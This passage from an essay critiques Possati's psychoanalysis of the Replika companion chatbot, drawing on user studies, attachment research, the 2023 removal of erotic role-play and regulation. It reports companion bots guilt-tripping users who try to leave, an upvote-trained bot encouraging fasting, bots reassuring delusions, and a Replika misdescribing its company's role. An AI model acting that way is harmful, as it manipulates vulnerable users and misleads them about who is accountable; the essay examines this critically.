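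Much of this criticism of the standard model comes from Russell. Possati adds a psychological reason why people specify their goals badly, which is plausible because people often want incompatible things and don't always know it. But many bad instructions have simpler causes. The owner of the burnt house, for example, forgot to specify that it should be left standing, and had no secret wish to lose it.

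Replika illustrates Russell's problem well, even if we set aside the role of mourning. Its engineers wanted happier users but measured upvotes, and people can like a reply that is bad for them. The woman who plans to go a day without eating may well upvote the bot for encouraging her. Juneja and Lomidze suggest that companies use harmful replies as negative examples when training their models. An engineer could do that without having heard of Mazurenko, and even a perfect understanding of Kuyda's grief would not have suggested it.

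The useful part of Possati's proposal is his advice that designers ask themselves why a particular objective appeals to them. A team proud of building a friend who never judges anyone may be slow to notice when a user needs someone to disagree. A colleague, not only an analyst, might point this out. It would also help to ask early, because of what Possati cites as the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do. But the chapter describes no system that became safer because somebody analysed its designers' wishes, and Possati stresses that nobody can fully predict an AI system's behaviour without running it.

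Possati also contradicts himself about whether controlling AI is an ethical problem. In the introduction to the 2023 book, he says it is not, because nobody can translate ethical principles into code. In the chapter on Replika, he writes that there can be no control of AI "without an ethical perspective". The second view fits the case better, because people at Replika chose to train the model on what users liked and could have given more weight to what was good for users.

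## Emotional bonds with chatbots and responsibility for them, 2022 to 2026

The abstract of Possati's article does not mention users' feelings for Replika, and the 2023 chapter discusses them in about two paragraphs. He bases this discussion on what he calls a careful examination of conversations in Facebook communities devoted to the app. He writes that users want a means of identification as well as a friend, and that they repress the bot's obvious limits to make room for that wish. He adds that they place hopes, dreams and desires in Replika through projective identification, which lets them accept those feelings and live with them. For example, a man too ashamed to admit that he is lonely might decide that his Replika is lonely, comfort it every evening, and find the feeling easier to bear.

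Possati quotes no posts from the Facebook fan group and does not say how many he read or how he chose them. He interviewed no users, and people who join a fan group are probably keener on the app than people who soon deleted it. He also doesn't analyse transference, although readers often take the article for a study of it. An analyst studies transference by following one patient's feelings over many sessions and comparing them with what the patient says about earlier relationships, which can't be done with posts in a Facebook group.

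### Do users repress the bot's limits?

Possati's claim that users repress Replika's limits is the easiest part of his account to check. He insists on the strict Freudian sense of repression, in which people are unaware of what they repress, so users who had repressed these limits should have trouble naming them.

In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, then interviewed 15 people from each group. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The Replika users felt much more love for their chatbot (6.6 on average, against 2.4 for ChatGPT users) and thought it was more sentient (5.4 against 2.1). About 28% of the Replika users believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 9% of the ChatGPT users.

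In the interviews, though, Replika users talked freely about what the app could not do. A divorced man of 52 considered himself married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her. He took her for walks in the park on his phone, but said it wasn't the same as holding hands with a human being. He called their world "make-believe" and said he was "not ready" to believe that she had thoughts or emotions. Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for this pattern, in which people feel real intimacy with a chatbot but don't accept that it is a person. About half of the Replika interviewees, however, did credit their companion with genuine human qualities.

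A psychoanalyst could object that people may know something in an interview but lose awareness of it while talking with the bot. The interviews give this some support, because many users said that the exchanges felt real at the time but stopped feeling real when they thought about them. But disavowal, Freud's term for knowing something and carrying on as if it were false, would describe these users better than repression. So would make-believe, which Krueger and Osler see in Kuyda's conversations with the Mazurenko bot.

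Possati has better support for the claim that users look for themselves in Replika. One interviewee, a man of 43 who believed he was mildly autistic, felt that AI thought much as he did, and he valued his Replika as a "blank slate" that could match him. A retired social scientist of 71 had noticed the same quality and thought it dangerous. "Everything about her echoes everything from you," he said. Both men were describing something close to projection, but they were well aware of it. (The survey also has a score for "similarity to user", which was higher for Replika. It asked people to pick the pair of circles that showed how connected they felt to the chatbot, so it measures closeness more than resemblance.)

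In an earlier study, *Ideal technologies, ideal women*, Depounti, Saukko and Natale (2022) analysed how members of a Reddit forum discussed their Replika girlfriends. They found the members projecting, in a looser sense of the term, ideals of technology and of women onto the bots. Three of the Replika users interviewed by Manoli and colleagues had also noticed men in such communities talking about female bots in demeaning ways. But ideals shared by a whole forum are hard to trace to any one person's private conflicts. Bourdieu's concept of habitus, which Possati applies to the software, would explain them more easily.

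One interviewee, a 40-year-old woman, had nightmares after her Replika brought sexualised violence into a role-play. She told herself that hurtful words like these were "not them" but came from programming that the Replikas couldn't control. Melanie Klein would have called this splitting, because it keeps a good companion separate from a bad one. The woman was partly right about the software, but the same programming had also produced the kind words.

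### Attachment, and apps that ask for care

Attachment theory explains much of this more simply. It holds that people have an innate system that leads them to seek out someone who seems reliable or protective when they are distressed. Psychologists first used it to explain infants' bonds with their parents. In the working paper *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (May 2026), De Freitas reviews the research on companion chatbots and argues that their users show all four usual signs of attachment.

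People who are attached want to stay close. Of 14 Replika users interviewed, some kept the app open while they worked, and others talked to it before bed or at lunch. In another survey, users rated their Replika as closer to them than anyone except a family member. People who are attached also suffer when they are separated, and the events of February 2023 bear on this.

The third sign is turning to the other for comfort. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

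De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence is weakest for the fourth sign, using the relationship as a secure base from which to do other things. In one six-week study, students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students who did not. But a four-week randomized trial and a 12-month study both raised the worry that companions weaken social skills or replace human company. Neither study compared users with people who had no AI. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result from a quasi-experiment on social media posts, and Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, said that the effects of these systems on people are not yet known.

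De Freitas helped to write several of the studies he relies on, and people who still use Replika are the most likely to rate it highly. Even so, his account explains why users go to the app when they are upset and miss it when it changes, without assuming that they have put part of themselves into it. It does less to explain why one person's Replika is timid and another's is bossy, which projection might explain. A researcher could test this by asking users which feelings they find hardest to accept in themselves and having independent raters judge whether their bots show those feelings, but none of the studies here did so.

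The idea that users can live more easily with what they project is harder to defend. According to Thomas Ogden, this works only if the other person can bear the feeling and change it before giving it back. A chatbot that mostly agrees with its users returns the feeling mostly unchanged. Some users seem to benefit anyway. One woman credited her Replika with teaching her self-respect, and the 40-year-old woman worked out a plan with hers for leaving the house after years of withdrawal. But the 43-year-old man had also seen people with apparent psychotic tendencies get reassurance for their delusions.

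De Freitas describes another process that looks like projective identification in reverse. Besides an attachment system, people have a caregiving system, which makes them want to comfort someone who seems distressed. An audit of five companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One bot wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described grabbing the user's wrist. Such messages kept people talking longer, and De Freitas suggests that they work partly by making users feel responsible for the bot.

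These users may feel guilty about closing an app, much as the analyst of Ogden's patient Mr K. felt guilty about charging him. But the analyst's guilt began with a feeling that Mr K. could not acknowledge, and the bot has no such feeling. Its maker has a commercial reason to keep people talking, which is enough to explain the messages. *The AI companion who cares*, a 2025 ethnography of Replika's Reddit forum, also identifies design features of the app that encourage emotional bonds.

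### February 2023

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned Replika, in part because the app did not verify ages and minors could access its sexual content. That same month, Replika's developer, Luka, removed erotic role-play. *Missing the human in AI* (Monti, Grünloh and Worthington, 2026) mentions the two events together but does not say that the ban caused the removal. In March, Luka let people who had signed up before February switch back to an earlier version.

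According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), roughly half of Replika's users had made it their romantic partner. Users on a Reddit forum with 60,000 members called their companions "lobotomized" and described themselves as heartbroken or "sexually rejected", and some reported suicidal thoughts.

De Freitas summarizes a study he co-wrote that compared Reddit posts from before and after the change, and from before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both updates angered users, but Replika's produced more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more complaints that the companion's personality had gone altogether. Users of either chatbot who had described it as an attachment partner were more likely to show poor mental health and to long for the old version. The researchers also asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things. They expected to mourn their companion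 more than any other technology, though less than a beloved pet. They did not expect to be much more disappointed by its loss, so "mourning" does seem to describe something other than annoyance at a worse product.

Projective identification would add something to this if users felt that they had lost a part of themselves. "Lobotomized" describes an injury to the companion rather than to the user. "Sexually rejected" might fit the theory better, since a man who is ashamed of his desires might place them in the bot, feel that the bot desires him, and then take its refusal as a judgment on him. But the app had flirted with its users and then turned them down, which most people would call rejection whether or not they had projected anything. To support Possati's theory, researchers would have to show that users grieved differently depending on what they had placed in the bot.

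Freud's account of mourning, which Possati applies only to the founder, fits Replika's users better, although Freud's mourners know that the person is gone. The users could not be sure of this, because the app still opened and the avatar still answered to its name. They were a little like a woman whose husband has advanced dementia and who does not know whether she is allowed to grieve yet. Then, in March, some of them got their companion back. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) note in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that people who lose a companion through an update or a shutdown get no closure, and that no platform has deliberately designed an ending.

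### Who owes users an answer?

Possati takes his ethics mainly from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. Discussions of responsibility usually focus on the person who acts, and in particular on whether that person knew what they were doing. Coeckelbergh adds the person affected, whom he calls the responsibility patient. A doctor who refuses someone an operation, for example, owes that person reasons they can understand, even if the decision was correct. This duty to give reasons is called answerability. On this view, engineers should make AI systems explainable so that somebody can give such reasons to the people the systems affect.

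Possati takes the idea further. He writes that real responsibility exists only in the relation between agent and patient, and that agents cannot act ethically until they meet the patient's request, whatever their principles or virtues. That goes too far for a companion chatbot, which should refuse if a user with an eating disorder asks for help with fasting. Coeckelbergh's version allows this refusal, since a company can owe users an explanation without having to do what they ask.

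Possati's list of agents also raises a difficulty, since it includes users, developers, programmers, designers, owners and software. He knows that critics accuse Latour's actor-network theory of ethical nihilism because, if everyone in the network is responsible, nobody in particular is. He replies that ethics remains his primary goal. He thinks it consists of understanding AI systems as "subjects and objects of ethically judgeable action" among many interactions between humans and nonhumans, rather than of universal norms or purely individual responsibilities.

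This restates the view that the critics object to and doesn't say whom a wronged user should complain to. Possati comes closer to an answer in the same passage, where he writes that humans must first take responsibility for responding to those who undergo their choices. He could have built on that by distinguishing the many people and machines that may contribute to a harm from those among them who can give reasons for it and do something about it.

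When Monti and colleagues asked their Replikas about Luka, one replied that the company was "not involved in the content of my conversation" and called itself an independent AI companion. A user who wanted to know in February 2023 why her Replika partner had changed overnight could not have relied on it for an explanation, but Luka could have given her one because people there had made the decision.

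*Alignment Is Not Enough* gives an idea of what answering users might have involved. It argues that Luka should have disclosed that the app was designed to produce attachment, supported users before altering a companion's personality, and watched for dependence among vulnerable people. It also calls for limits on changing companions without their users' consent. That last demand is hard to reconcile with the Italian authority's concern about minors, because a company can't wait for every adult user's consent before it protects children. Answerability requires Luka to give reasons to both groups, but it doesn't settle what to do when their interests conflict.

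### The promise of care

Monti and colleagues, who work in philosophy, human-computer interaction and law, studied Replika by using it. For about two weeks in September 2023, each talked to the free version and kept a journal. One asked for a friendly selfie and received a blurred "romantic" one, with an invitation to pay for a subscription. She was repelled, but later felt sorry for her apologetic bot and bought it jeans. Another evening she told her partner she would be down for dinner in a minute and stayed online for half an hour, although she wasn't enjoying herself.

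In "Psychoanalyzing artificial intelligence: the case of Replika", Luca M. Possati concludes that Replika indirectly dehumanises its users. Following the ethics of care, he holds that dignity depends on relations between vulnerable people who can recognize each other's vulnerability. Replika invites users to confide their needs as if to someone who cares, but it has no needs of its own and can't return the care. Users are really taking part in a relationship, but with a simulation that a company sells.

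Possati and Monti et al. both judge Replika by the relationship it creates with users, but they disagree about whether the software is an agent in that relationship. Possati thinks it is, and that it can hold what users project into it. Monti et al. think there is nobody there to hold anything, which makes it easier to see why the company is responsible for the app.

Monti and colleagues' argument from reciprocity is weaker than it looks, because people talk to the dead and love fictional characters without any obvious loss of dignity. Nearly all the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* said they would still prefer human relationships if circumstances allowed, and many saw the app as a supplement. Monti and colleagues accept that Replika can be a fairly safe place for self-aware users to practise, and that their short trial of one version doesn't support broad generalizations. Their most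 convincing criticism is that Luka advertises a companion "who cares" and then charges extra for parts of the relationship.

### What regulators require

Regulators have mostly made more specific demands. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and for failing to check users' ages. That September the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots (cited in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, 2025). In October California enacted SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

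European law says more about dignity. Monti and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act mentions it in several recitals and requires high-risk systems to be assessed for their effects on fundamental rights, though a companion chatbot may not count as high-risk. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, obliges the states that join it to protect human dignity. Its explanatory notes warn against making AI seem human in ways that interfere with dignity. Monti and colleagues want lawmakers to apply this idea directly to products like Replika because they think rights such as privacy and equality don't cover the harm they describe.

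None of these rules is based on Possati's work. An inspector doesn't need a theory of the founder's unconscious to check whether an app verifies ages or responds properly to a suicidal user. But none of the rules requires a company to tell users why it has changed their companion, which Replika's users were asking in February 2023.
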